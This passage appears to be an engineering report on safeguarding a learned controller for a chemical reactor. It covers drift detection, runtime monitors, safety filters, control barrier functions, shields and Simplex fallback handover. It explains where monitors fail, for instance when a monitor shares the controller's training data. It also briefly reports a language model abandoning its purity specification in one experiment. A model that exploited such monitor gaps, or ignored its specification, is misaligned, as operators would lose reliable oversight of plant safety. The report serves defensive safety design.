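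gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

With an allowance k of 0.2 °C, ordinary noise mostly cancels out. The total climbs steadily once the residual exceeds 0.2 °C, which happens when the jacket has lost 8% of its heat transfer. An alarm limit of 3 °C would therefore detect the deposits by about day 80.

Recalibration can hide this drift. If engineers refit the heat balance to recent data every week, each new model's baseline includes the current deposits, and the residual never exceeds about 0.02 °C. They should keep the original model as a reference and track how far the refitted value of U has moved.

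The cumulative sum did no better than guessing in the experiment by Mittag and colleagues, with an average score of 0.495. One likely reason is that a landing craft has no steady state, so its normal motion also adds to the sum. The method is much better suited to a reactor that runs at 80 °C for months, though start-ups and product changes would need separate limits.

Drift also affects the learned controller directly. Adelard notes that AI systems are more susceptible to drift than conventional software, and that even gradual sensor wear can cause it. Training a controller on a wider range of conditions makes it more tolerant of drift, but may reduce its accuracy under ordinary conditions.

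### Monitors trained on the controller's data

Any detector that learns what is normal from the controller's training data has the same gaps as that data. Adelard makes this point about out-of-distribution monitors and expects them to face many of the same assurance problems as the AI they check.

The effect on coverage can be large. Suppose 60% of the controller's dangerous failures have nothing to do with the training data, and the monitor detects 95% of those. The other 40% come from errors in the simulation that trained both controller and monitor, and the monitor detects only 20% of them. Coverage is then

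0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65

At two failures a year, the monitor misses an average of 0.7 a year instead of the 0.1 that the 95% figure implied. A test on faults created with the same simulation would not reveal the difference.

The heat balance is less prone to this problem if engineers derive it from physical properties and plant measurements, preferably from sensors the controller doesn't use. It will still have errors, but they are unlikely to coincide with the controller's.

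### Combining two monitors

*RADICS* (Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines two monitors. A black-box monitor measures how close the whole system is to failure and transfers control to a safe controller when the system enters a danger region. A white-box monitor estimates how well the AI is handling the situation, and this estimate is used in a questionable region just before the danger region. If the AI seems confident there, it may continue up to the edge of the danger region. If not, the safe controller takes over sooner.

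The team tried this on simulated traffic lights at four junctions. The safe controller changed the lights on a fixed timer. The AI moved traffic about 10% faster than the timer in the conditions it had trained on. The monitors transferred control to the timer when average speed fell below 4 metres a second or was forecast to. The AI regained control only after at least 60 seconds and if measured and predicted speeds were both above 5 metres a second.

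For five minutes the team then removed most of the cars from seven of the eight entry roads. The AI's average speed dropped to 3.42 metres a second, even though traffic was lighter. The black-box monitor alone raised the average to 4.66, but control kept switching back and forth because each recovery returned it to an AI that still couldn't handle the traffic. Both monitors together raised it to 5.06. The timer alone would have averaged 5.90; the combination was slower because it handed over control late. Over the whole run, however, the combination averaged 5.94 and the timer 5.65.

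The result is stronger evidence for prediction than for confidence values. In this version, the white-box monitor simulated the next 100 seconds of traffic every ten seconds and never inspected the neural network's internal state. A heat balance could similarly project the reactor's temperature a few minutes ahead. The test also covered only one unusual condition, which the team chose because the AI handled it badly.

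Wheatman and colleagues state that their design works only where no single decision can cause total failure, because the black-box monitor reacts after conditions have started to deteriorate. Whether the reactor meets this condition depends on how far one pair of setpoints can move the temperature before the next reading arrives.

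## Limiting and correcting commands before they reach the plant

Runtime monitors raise an alarm once something looks wrong. Command limits and safety filters act on every command. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls physical equipment, notes that a filter can replace an unsafe command even when no alarm has sounded. In the reactor, these safeguards sit between the learned controller and the flow controllers. They change individual setpoints without taking over from the learned controller.

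### Caps, rate limits and joint limits

Caps and rate limits check whether a command is out of range or changing too fast, the same way a simple monitor checks sensor readings, but they hold the command at the limit instead of raising an alarm. Retraining the network doesn't affect these limits.

Limiting each command separately can still allow a dangerous combination. Suppose feed f can range from 0 to 100% of its maximum flow and coolant c from 30% to 100%. The reaction releases 5f kW, and the jacket removes 250 + 5(c − 30) kW. With feed at 100% and coolant at 30%, both within their limits, the reaction releases 500 kW but the jacket removes only 250 kW. If every 50 kW of surplus heat warms the vessel by 1 °C a minute, the temperature rises by 5 °C a minute, the rate assumed in the hazard study.

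A joint limit requires the jacket to remove at least as much heat as the reaction releases:

5f ≤ 250 + 5(c − 30), or f ≤ c + 20

This rules out about 18% of the combinations that the caps allow. The owner could get the same protection from separate caps by holding feed to 50%, but that would rule out half of the combinations.

When a command breaks the joint limit, the filter replaces it with the permitted command that has the smallest total squared change. Feed at 100 and coolant at 30 exceed the limit by 50 points. The smallest correction lowers feed and raises coolant by 25 points each, giving f = 75 and c = 55, where heat release and removal are both 375 kW. The squared changes total 25² + 25² = 1,250, compared with 50² = 2,500 if the filter had cut only the feed. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes the same method for cooling data centres.

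The calculation assumes that coolant flow changes at once. If the flow is still at 30% when feed reaches 75%, the vessel has 125 kW too much heat until the flow increases to match. The filter should therefore apply the rule to measured coolant flow, holding feed at 50% and letting it rise to 75% as the flow increases.

Rate limits give the other safeguards more time to act. Suppose the reactor is in balance at 80 °C, with feed at 70% and coolant at 50%, when the controller's temperature sensor sticks at 78 °C. Without a rate limit or a joint limit, the controller could jump to 100% feed and 30% coolant and trip the plant in three minutes. If each setpoint can move only two percentage points a minute in the dangerous direction, the heat surplus grows by 20 kW a minute and the vessel takes just over eight minutes to reach 95 °C. The heat-balance monitor, with its 1.2 °C alarm limit, would detect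 the mismatch in the fourth minute, when the vessel is at about 84 °C.

The same limit must not apply in the safe direction. At two points a minute, raising coolant from 50% to 100% would take 25 minutes. Engineers should let coolant rise and feed fall much faster than coolant can fall or feed can rise. They should also build the rate limits into the filter's calculation, because a separate limiter after the filter can block its corrections. If the filter sets feed to 75% and coolant to 55% but a limiter holds coolant at 40%, the vessel still has 75 kW too much heat.

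### Control barrier functions

The joint limit never lets the vessel warm up, even at 80 °C, where some warming would be harmless. A control barrier function relaxes the limit when the plant is far from danger and tightens it as danger approaches. It is a function B of the plant's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

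dB/dt ≥ −γB

where γ is a rate constant. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) gives this as a common form of the condition, and the filter again chooses the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

For the reactor, suppose the owner sets a limit of 89 °C, just below the alarm at 90 °C. Then B = 89 − T, and with γ = 0.2 per minute the condition becomes

dT/dt ≤ 0.2 × (89 − T)

The temperature may rise by 1.0 °C a minute at 84 °C but only by 0.2 °C a minute at 88 °C. Combining each permitted rise with the heat figures gives a joint limit on feed and coolant. The last column gives the correction when the learned controller requests 100% feed and 30% coolant.

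| Vessel temperature | Largest permitted rise per minute | Joint limit | Corrected feed and coolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 1.8 °C | f ≤ c + 38 | 84% and 46% |
| 84 °C | 1.0 °C | f ≤ c + 30 | 80% and 50% |
| 88 °C | 0.2 °C | f ≤ c + 22 | 76% and 54% |
| 89 °C | 0 °C | f ≤ c + 20 | 75% and 55% |
| 90 °C | −0.2 °C (must cool) | f ≤ c + 18 | 74% and 56% |

At the limit, the barrier gives the same rule as the simple heat balance. The learned controller should already have handed over control at 86 °C, but the filter can apply the later rows to whichever controller is active.

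The rate constant γ has to suit the time between commands. With γ = 0.2 and one command a minute, the gap to 89 °C shrinks by at most a fifth each minute. With γ = 1.5, the rule would permit a rise of 7.5 °C a minute at 84 °C, enough to take the vessel past the limit before the next command.

A limit the owner cares about may not make a valid barrier. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) explains that the equipment must be able to keep the plant from crossing the edge of the safe set, and that designers must look for a smaller set if it can't. In a simulated stirred reactor, *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) found that the set of controllable states covered the whole temperature range but only part of the concentration range. Below a certain reactant concentration, no coolant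 temperature could keep the reactor stable, so a barrier based only on temperature would have missed that boundary.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter accepts a command only if it can find a safe way to continue afterwards. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, write the standard version as an optimisation over the next N commands:

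minimise ‖û − u₀‖²

subject to xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, with every state and command within its limits and x_N in a terminal set

Here û is the proposed command, u₀ is the command the filter sends, and the matrices A and B are used to predict how the plant will respond. The terminal set contains states from which the plant can stay safe indefinitely. Without it, the filter could approve a plan that looks safe for ten minutes but leads to an unavoidable runaway in the eleventh.

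Suppose the reactor is at 84 °C and the learned controller requests 80% feed and 40% coolant. The heat surplus of 100 kW would raise the temperature by 2 °C in the next minute, so the barrier above would reject the command. A predictive filter can accept it because it predicts further ahead. If coolant can rise by ten percentage points a minute, it reaches 50% and then 60%, while the vessel warms to 86 °C, then 87 °C, and stays there. At 88 °C the filter would reject the same request because the vessel would pass 89 °C within a minute.

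Looking ahead can make a filter less restrictive. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) tested this in a simulation with temperature limits of 26 °C and a target of 20 °C. Filters with and without prediction both kept temperatures within the limits, but the one that looked 40 steps ahead brought two of the temperatures closer to the target.

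Yin and colleagues tested a predictive filter on a simulated plant of four connected water tanks. They sent deliberately poor commands in 100 runs of 100 steps for each setting. Without a filter, up to 94% of the steps broke a safety limit. With the predictive filter, or either of two learned filters, none did. The benchmark simulated the tanks with a linear model, the kind the predictive filter relies on, so this is good evidence that the method works when its model is right.

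Rosenthal's distillation experiment used a simpler check. Before each new purity target took effect, a gate copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and tested the result against nine limits. If the run broke a limit, the gate substituted the last target it had accepted. In one group of tests, the gate cut the worst accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.77. It never intervened in 120 checks at the column's normal operating point. But the copy matched the simulated column exactly, so the experiment didn't show how the gate would perform with an imperfect model. The substitute also needs checking, since a target that was safe half an hour ago may be unsafe after the feed has changed.

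Live evidence comes from cooling systems in two commercial buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes trials run with the building-management company Trane Technologies, in which a learned controller recommended setpoints to the existing controllers. It could choose an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ limit

where μ is the predicted sensor reading, σ the model's uncertainty and α a safety factor. With α = 2 and a limit of 89 °C, a prediction of 87 °C would pass if σ were 0.8 °C but fail if σ were 1.5 °C. As with health monitors, a small σ doesn't prove that the prediction is right.

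An assessor should check which limit a published filter protects. The filter in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) uses room temperature and the electricity price to make sure a building meets requests from the grid operator. Breaking that kind of limit costs money or makes occupants uncomfortable, so success there is weak evidence that a filter can prevent a runaway.

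### Shields built from formal rules

A shield also overrides unsafe commands, but it uses logical rules and a simplified plant model with a finite number of states. Software works backwards from the forbidden states to find every command that could lead to one.

Suppose the model divides the reactor's temperature into bands of 80–83, 83–86 and 86–89 °C, and forbids anything higher. In one minute, high feed can raise the temperature by up to two bands and medium feed by one, while low feed never raises it. The shield then permits any feed in the lowest band, low or medium feed in the middle band, and only low feed in the top band. If unreacted material can push the temperature above the top band even with low feed, that band is no longer safe. The software then excludes it and permits only low or medium feed in the lowest band and only low feed in the middle one.

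Shields can also enforce rules about order, such as "do not raise feed until measured coolant flow has risen", which a cap can't do. Their weakness is the number of states they must cover. Five plant variables with 50 bands each give 50⁵, or about 312 million, combinations. Wider bands reduce that number but make the shield forbid more commands than necessary. A shield's proof applies only to the simplified model, so the engineer still has to show that the real vessel can't jump two bands when the model allows only one.

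*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) mentions a variant that verifies the learned controller beforehand and shields it only in the regions that need it. This reduces unnecessary corrections, but those regions would have to be mapped again if the controller were retrained.

### Checking neural certificates while they run

Engineers often struggle to write a valid barrier function by hand, so some researchers train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to act as one. The network proves nothing until someone has verified that it meets the barrier conditions. Henzinger and colleagues show that this verification quickly becomes difficult as networks grow. For a spacecraft docking problem, a conventional verification tool took 50 seconds to check a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds to check one with four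 such layers. It failed to finish within two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons.

Their alternative checks only the part of the certificate that the system might soon need. At each step, a monitor uses the known limits on commands to calculate every state the spacecraft could reach within a set time. If none is unsafe, the monitor continues. Otherwise, it finds the nearby edge of the certificate's safe set and checks the barrier conditions there. The network is piecewise linear, so each check reduces to a set of linear inequalities. A failed check triggers a warning and can start a backup controller.

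The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds a step on average, while the spacecraft received a command every 100 milliseconds. The monitor found more faults when it looked further ahead. For a 16-layer network that had failed conventional verification, it flagged 5 of 323 simulated flights when it looked four seconds ahead and 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

The guarantee requires the monitor to look ahead by h + 2ε and finish each check within ε, where h is the time the backup needs to act and ε is the interval between readings. At the reactor, a fallback that needed five minutes would require a seven-minute forecast, calculated in under a minute, if readings arrived every minute. That speed would probably be easier to achieve than a forecast that includes every temperature the vessel could actually reach. Henzinger and colleagues warn that a backup may still act too late if the system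 is already close to its safety limit. The times they report are averages, which don't establish the worst case.

### When the model is wrong

A filter can be no better than its prediction of the plant. If deposits cut the jacket's heat removal by 20%, the corrected command of 75% feed and 55% coolant removes 300 kW instead of 375 kW. The vessel then warms by 1.5 °C a minute and reaches the trip in ten minutes, while the joint limit shows a perfect balance. Engineers can write the rule for a fouled jacket instead:

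f ≤ 0.8c + 16

With coolant at 55%, this permits 60% feed instead of 75%. The margin reduces production, and owners will want to recover the lost output whenever the jacket is clean.

A filter with a poor model can do more harm than no filter. Yin and colleagues also tested the predictive filter on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The filter used a linear model, but the cart was nonlinear. In one test with moderately disturbed commands, the cart broke its limits in 23% of steps without the filter and 68% with it. A learned filter had no violations in that test. On the four-tank plant, it needed about 120 times fewer calculations per step than the predictive filter. The learned filter runs without a plant model, but the safety proof Yin and colleagues offer uses the model matrices A and B, so the assessor still has to trust a model.

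*A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (Zhou and Matias, 2026) gives a closer example from process control. It describes simulations of an industrial polymerisation reactor in which the reaction released 20% more heat than expected and the cooling system transferred 20% less. A model predictive controller that still used the original model tripped the reactor in all ten runs under these conditions. Five of those runs also included an unmodelled change in the reaction. The controller relied on the same kind of prediction as a safety filter, though it wasn't one.

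Their conventional design completed all 20 of its batches, including ten under those conditions. The temperature controller calculates how much cooling is needed, even when the plant can't supply that much, and a second controller cuts the feed when that amount becomes too large. This enforces a joint limit through measurement instead of prediction. A predictive controller that kept updating its model also completed all 20 batches, finishing them only 0.7% to 1.4% sooner on average. For a limit on heat removal, an owner should try the conventional design before building a predictive filter.

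A wrong measurement has a similar effect to a wrong model. If the sensor sticks at 78 °C, the barrier treats the vessel as 11 °C below its limit and lets the temperature rise by 2.2 °C a minute. The real vessel could go from 80 °C to the trip in about seven minutes without breaking the filter's rule. The fixed rule f ≤ c + 20 doesn't use the thermometer, so the fault wouldn't affect it. An owner who prefers the barrier should make it use the higher of the two temperature readings that the hazard study called for.

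### When no safe command remains

Sometimes every available command breaks a limit. Suppose unreacted material is releasing 700 kW. With feed at zero and coolant at 100%, the jacket removes only 600 kW, so the vessel warms by 2 °C a minute whatever the filter does. Zhou and Matias note that there may be no permitted feed in such cases, but that this can't happen if the cooling system can handle the heat with the feed off.

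Predictive filters can also steer a plant into such a state. In the cart test with the most heavily disturbed commands, the conventional filter's solver found no permitted command. Yin and colleagues explain that a filter with a short forecast can make small corrections that satisfy the limits for now but gradually lead to a state where no permitted command remains.

The engineer has to decide in advance what happens when the filter finds no safe command. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) describes a recovery mode that permits temporary violations and steers the plant back towards its limits. That may suit a comfort limit, or a reactor limit with ample margin beyond it. In the building trials, the learned controller handed control back to the existing system when it had no safe action. For the reactor, the simplest response is to stop the feed, open the coolant fully and hand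 over to the fallback controller, with the trip still in place. The filter must never respond to a solver error by passing the original command through. An assessor can test this by giving the filter a state for which no solution exists.

### Late, erratic and unnecessary corrections

A correction must arrive before the command takes effect. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that barrier filters for some nonlinear systems must solve problems whose maximum computing time is hard to bound. The reactor's one-minute cycle leaves more time to compute than a robot's, but a filter that usually takes two seconds could still take two minutes on a difficult case. Engineers can set a deadline of, say, 20 seconds, after which the filter sends the next command from its last safe plan.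 A vessel warming by 5 °C a minute gains almost 2 °C in that time, so the temperature limit must allow for the rise.

Another remedy is to do most of the calculation beforehand. In the temperature simulation with the 26 °C limits, a precomputed approximation cut average computing time by a factor of 10 to 100 and controlled the temperatures about as well. The approximation needs its own verification.

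Jäger and colleagues also warn that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can switch a correction on and off repeatedly, which wears out valves. How serious this is depends on the filter's design. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) states that most existing filters intervene either fully or not at all. Suppose a filter replaces 80% feed with 50% whenever the temperature reading exceeds 86 °C. Readings that alternate between 85.9 and 86.1 °C would move the feed by 30 percentage points every minute. With the reactor's barrier function, the same change in reading shifts the joint limit by only 0.4 points.

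An owner who needs an on-off rule can start the correction at 86 °C and end it at 85 °C. Gradually blending the learned command with a safe one also gives smoother control, but the blended command needs its own check. For example, an equal blend of an unsafe command (100% feed, 30% coolant) and a safe one (50% feed, 50% coolant) gives 75% feed and 40% coolant, which still releases 75 kW too much heat.

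Filters also correct commands that would have done no harm. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes 10,000 simulated scenarios in which a learned planner moved a robot arm near a person. Each protective measure raised the share of safe runs, and combining them raised it further, but the system sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no percentages, so a plant owner can't judge the trade-off from this account.

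Badly placed limits cause many such interventions. Of the 590 interventions in Rosenthal's larger series of tests, 534 involved a purity target that lay exactly on a safety limit. Even a rounding error could then count as a violation, so Rosenthal had to add a small numerical tolerance. Owners should leave room between the normal target and the filter's limit, or operators will start to see corrections as a nuisance.

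### Learned controllers that depend on correction

If a learned controller proposes unsafe commands and the filter corrects them all, the plant's records show no violations. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), which studies building heating and cooling, argues that the filter deserves the credit in this case, and separates the controller's contribution to safety from the filter's. It also tests the controller with the filter switched off, which for a reactor should be done in a simulator.

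Suppose the reactor's filter corrects three commands a day in January and 200 a day in June. The flow controllers receive only safe setpoints in both months, but a filter fault in June would expose the plant to far more unsafe commands. The assessor should ask for the number and size of corrections and the reason for each. An owner could take the controller out of service for investigation when corrections exceed 1% of commands, or about 14 a day. A rise may come from a fouled jacket or a badly placed target, so the owner shouldn't assume that retraining will solve it.

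Training can create this dependence if the reward depends only on what happens after correction, because the controller isn't penalized for proposing unsafe actions. Training without the filter has drawbacks too. In *FAITH* (2026), a controller that didn't learn to work with its filter earned less reward and was slightly less safe, possibly because it proposed more unsafe actions.

A better approach keeps the filter in place during training and discourages the controller from proposing commands that need correction. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, did this by pulling the controller's choices towards the filter's safe set. Their method had no violations in simulated cart-pole tasks, but in simulations of more complex moving robots it reduced violations only in some settings.

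Fixing the cause of an error can work better than correcting it repeatedly. In Rosenthal's experiment, the language model sometimes abandoned its purity specification, and the gate limited the resulting error but did not restore the correct target. Adding one line to the model's instructions reduced this failure from six runs in ten to none. Ten runs are too few to show that the problem was gone, so the gate would still be needed.

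## Handing control to a fallback controller

Command limits and safety filters leave the learned controller in charge of the reactor. If it keeps proposing bad setpoints or stops sending any, a conventional temperature controller has to take over as the fallback. The fallback must take over while it can still keep the temperature below the trip point, so much of the design work goes into determining how late the handover can safely begin.

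### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often use the Simplex architecture for this handover. A high-performance controller runs the plant most of the time, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A simple controller, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, can take over at any time. Decision logic reads the plant's state and selects which controller's commands reach the valves.

Lui Sha set out the reasoning behind Simplex in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other. According to Nesti and colleagues, its original purpose was to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. A learned controller poses the same problem. The safety argument depends on the simple controller and the decision logic, so it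 still holds after the learned controller is retrained, as long as the limits on that controller's commands stay in place.

Some software can be monitored by checking only its output. For example, a program can confirm that a list is in order, however it was sorted, and run a slow but trusted sorting routine if it isn't. A feed setpoint of 75% can't be judged by its value alone, because it may be harmless at one moment and dangerous ten minutes later. Simplex therefore checks whether the fallback controller could still bring the plant to a safe state.

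### Which states the fallback can recover

The recoverable region is the set of plant states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its safety limits. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues point out that a formally verified fallback's guarantee holds only if the plant starts in a suitable state. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call finding this region a key step in deciding when to switch.

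Temperature alone doesn't define the region. A vessel at 92 °C that is cooling may be in less danger than one at 88 °C that is heating quickly. Let z be the number of degrees above 80 °C and v the rise in °C a minute, and suppose that the reactor behaves as follows with the fallback in charge:

dz/dt = v

dv/dt = −(4/225)z − 0.1v

The hotter the vessel, the harder the fallback works against the rise. To find the recoverable region, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the fallback is in charge. One that works here is

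V = (z/15)² + (v/2)²

The rate of change of V is −0.05v², which is never positive. If V is below 1 when the fallback takes over, it therefore stays below 1, which keeps z below 15 and the vessel below the 95 °C trip. The states with V below 1 form an ellipse. The fallback can recover from any rise slower than 2 °C a minute at 80 °C, 1.6 °C a minute at 89 °C, and 1.2 °C a minute at 92 °C.

The ellipse leaves out some states from which the fallback could recover. When the temperature is 92.6 °C and rising by 1.2 °C a minute, V is 1.07, just outside the ellipse, but the equations give a peak of 94.8 °C. Leaving out such states is a safe error, but an error in the equations may not be. These equations ignore unreacted material in the vessel, which a real analysis would have to include as a third quantity.

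Jäger and colleagues note that a fixed ellipse of recoverable states takes almost no computing time but can force needless handovers, while recalculating the region at every step fits current conditions better but may not finish in time. Their own method calculates many small regions beforehand, one for each range of conditions, and uses only states that are recoverable under all the conditions that could apply during the recovery. For the reactor, engineers could prepare a region for each range of coolant temperature. If the coolant might warm from one range into the next, the decision logic would use only the states in both regions.

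### The last safe moment to switch

The decision logic must switch to the fallback early enough that every state the plant could reach before the fallback takes effect is recoverable. A recoverable current state isn't enough, because the learned controller's commands keep affecting the plant until the handover is complete.

Suppose the temperature can rise by at most 1.2 °C a minute. Detection and switching take two minutes, including the wait for the next reading. The fallback then takes four more minutes to bring the rate of rise linearly to zero, because material already in the vessel keeps reacting after it reduces the feed.

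- During the delay the vessel warms by 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 °C.
- While the fallback slows the rise, the average rate is 0.6 °C a minute, so the vessel warms by another 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 °C.

The overshoot is 4.8 °C. The sensor may also read 1 °C too low. The handover must therefore start by the time the reading reaches 95 − 4.8 − 1 = 89.2 °C. In general,

T_switch = T_trip − e − r(d + s/2)

where e is the sensor error, r the fastest possible rise, d the delay and s the time the fallback needs to stop the rise. The table changes one assumption at a time.

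| Assumption | Latest reading at which to switch |
|---|---|
| As above | 89.2 °C |
| One more minute of delay | 88.0 °C |
| One more minute for the fallback to stop the rise | 88.6 °C |
| Sensor error of 2 °C | 88.2 °C |
| Rise of up to 5 °C a minute | 74.0 °C |

A minute of delay adds twice as much to the temperature rise as a minute of slower recovery, because the vessel is still heating at full speed during the delay. A monitor that waits for two alarms in a row before acting adds that minute of delay. Using the ellipse would also lower the threshold, to 88.6 °C, because it allows a rise of 1.2 °C a minute only up to 92 °C.

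The last row uses the rate from the hazard study and the generous assumption that the fallback could still stop the rise in four minutes. The resulting handover temperature is below the normal running temperature, so no handover could start early enough. The fallback is useful only if something outside the learned controller limits the temperature rise to about 1.2 °C a minute. With a clean jacket, the joint limit f ≤ c + 32 does this because it allows at most 60 kW of surplus heat.

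In the earlier example, the owner set the upper limit of the operating envelope at 86 °C. That leaves a margin of 3.2 °C, enough for another two minutes and 40 seconds of delay. The operator's alarm at 90 °C comes too late to start a handover, so an owner who wants it to prompt a manual switch has to set it lower.

### Transfer without a jump in the valves

An idle controller can cause an upset as soon as it takes over. Suppose the fallback sets coolant flow, as a percentage of its maximum, by the rule

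c = 5(T − 80) + I

where I is the integral term. The learned controller has run the vessel at 79 °C for a week. The fallback, still calculating in the background, has treated this as one degree too cold and has reduced I until it reached zero. Now the vessel is at 86 °C with coolant at 55%, and the handover begins. The fallback requests 5 × 6 + 0 = 30%. The coolant flow drops by 25 points just when the vessel needs it, which adds 125 kW of surplus heat and speeds up the rise by 2.5 °C a minute.

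The remedy, known as bumpless transfer, is to keep resetting I while the fallback is idle so that the fallback's output matches the current flow. At 86 °C and 55% flow, I becomes 25. The valve stays where it is at handover and moves from there. The software should match the measured flow, not the learned controller's last request, because a safety filter may have changed that request.

A perfectly smooth handover can be too gentle in an emergency, when the feed should fall at once and extra coolant does no harm in the short term. Engineers can therefore let the fallback controller cut feed and increase coolant suddenly when it takes over, but require the opposite changes to be gradual.

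Another approach is to blend the two controllers, giving the fallback more weight as the plant nears its limit. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two can cancel each other out, or settle the system in a state that neither would have produced alone. If the learned controller pushed the temperature up while the fallback pushed it down, the reactor might stay at 88 °C indefinitely. Jäger and colleagues also consider blended designs hard to prove safe. For a plant with limits as clear as the reactor's, a complete switch with matched outputs is easier to justify.

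### Giving control back

Nesti and colleagues use two thresholds on a Lyapunov function, because with only one, control could switch back and forth every few minutes. Their fallback controller takes over when the function's value reaches 1 and returns control only when that value falls below 0.1. For the reactor's function V, 0.1 corresponds to 84.7 °C when the temperature is steady.

The controller may still be faulty after the plant recovers, however, as the traffic-light experiment by Wheatman and colleagues showed. Suppose a fault in the reactor's learned controller persists, and in each cycle the vessel takes six minutes to heat, the handover takes six and cooling takes twelve. That makes 60 handovers a day. Even if the fallback failed in only one handover in 1,000, it would fail about once every 17 days.

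The conditions for returning control to the learned controller should therefore cover that controller as well as the plant. The owner could require a temperature below 82 °C for 30 minutes, no active alarm from any monitor, and learned commands that would have passed the filter throughout that time. After a second handover within a day, a person should have to find the cause before anyone restores the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues built a version of this requirement into a wheeled rover, which stays stopped after an emergency stop until an operator acknowledges the stop.

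The outputs also have to match when control returns to the learned controller. A learned controller that uses recent history, or takes its own previous command as an input, may need several minutes of live readings before its first command makes sense.

### Tests on a pendulum, robots and simulated cars

Three recent studies tested versions of Simplex, none of them on a process plant. Nesti and colleagues began with a laboratory pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with an upright pole at its end. A neural network with 769 parameters balanced the pole. The fallback controller multiplied two angles and two speeds by fixed numbers, and the recoverable region was an ellipsoid derived from a Lyapunov function. In the example they report, the network responded to a strong push by driving the pole towards falling. The decision logic switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole,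 and the network then resumed control.

Nesti and colleagues state that a guarantee requires the logic to predict the state one step ahead, since a single bad command could carry the pole out of the recoverable region before the next check. They left this step out because their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate and because timing was tight, with the trip to the network and back taking up to 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. They saw no failure from omitting it. To check the ellipsoid, they varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5% and found no unrecoverable state inside it, though they accept that such sampling can't prove there are none.

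The rover drove along a 20-metre corridor. As it approached an obstacle, the safety software capped its speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1, and then stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover began stopping within 100 milliseconds. It also completed the course after a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands.

The rover's side stopping zones are a poor model for a plant. The team sized the forward zone for the rover's top speed of 3 metres a second, but made the side zones smaller to avoid false stops, partly because the network could not normally request more than 1 metre a second. The side zones thus relied on a limit in the network they were meant to guard against, and the simulated attack removed that limit. For the same reason, the reactor's rate of 1.2 °C a minute needs a limit enforced outside the learned controller.

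Jäger and colleagues measured how far ahead the decision logic must predict. Their wheeled robot had to stay within one metre of a path. Its fallback was a conventional steering rule in two versions, a slower one with a larger recoverable region and a faster one that recovered sooner. In 4,000 idealised simulations, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path, although the logic predicted only one 0.05-second step ahead.

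A real robot did not do so well. The table adds up the results for all three fallback arrangements and all three path curvatures.

| Look-ahead | Handovers | Times the robot broke the limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The real robot needed 15 times the look-ahead that was enough in the idealised simulation, which left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. A more detailed simulation had suggested that 0.5 seconds was enough. The three failures at 0.5 seconds happened when the arrangement that combined both fallbacks switched straight to the faster one. Seventy handovers without a failure are encouraging, but they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

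The team then let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The decision logic took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, in a 50-millisecond cycle. For the reactor, engineers should measure the two-minute delay and the four-minute recovery on the plant itself, because a model that omits a sticky valve or a slow thermometer will underestimate both.

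In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce unnecessary interventions. In their simulated cars, a conventional detector checks for obstacles with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and brakes if the neural network has missed one. Their design adds two-way communication between the safety software and the driving software. If a plan would break a limit, the safety software can send back which one and let the driving software revise the plan once before braking. It can also use the network's estimate of the lane markings to determine whether an obstacle is in the way.

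The team ran each configuration ten times. With an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed every time. Neither the older, one-way safety design nor the new one crashed, but neither finished the route, because each run ended once the car had braked to a halt. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the older design finished one of its ten runs and the new design finished seven. The team tested the second-try feature separately in another simulator, where 29 of 39 runs reached the end.

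The mathematical guarantee requires the lane estimate to be independent of the obstacle detection it helps to check. Bansal and colleagues say their network meets this condition. But that one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so a fault common to both seems quite possible. Their analysis shows that the new design can be riskier than the older one if both outputs are wrong. They also assumed working sensors, correct lane estimates and obstacles that don't move.

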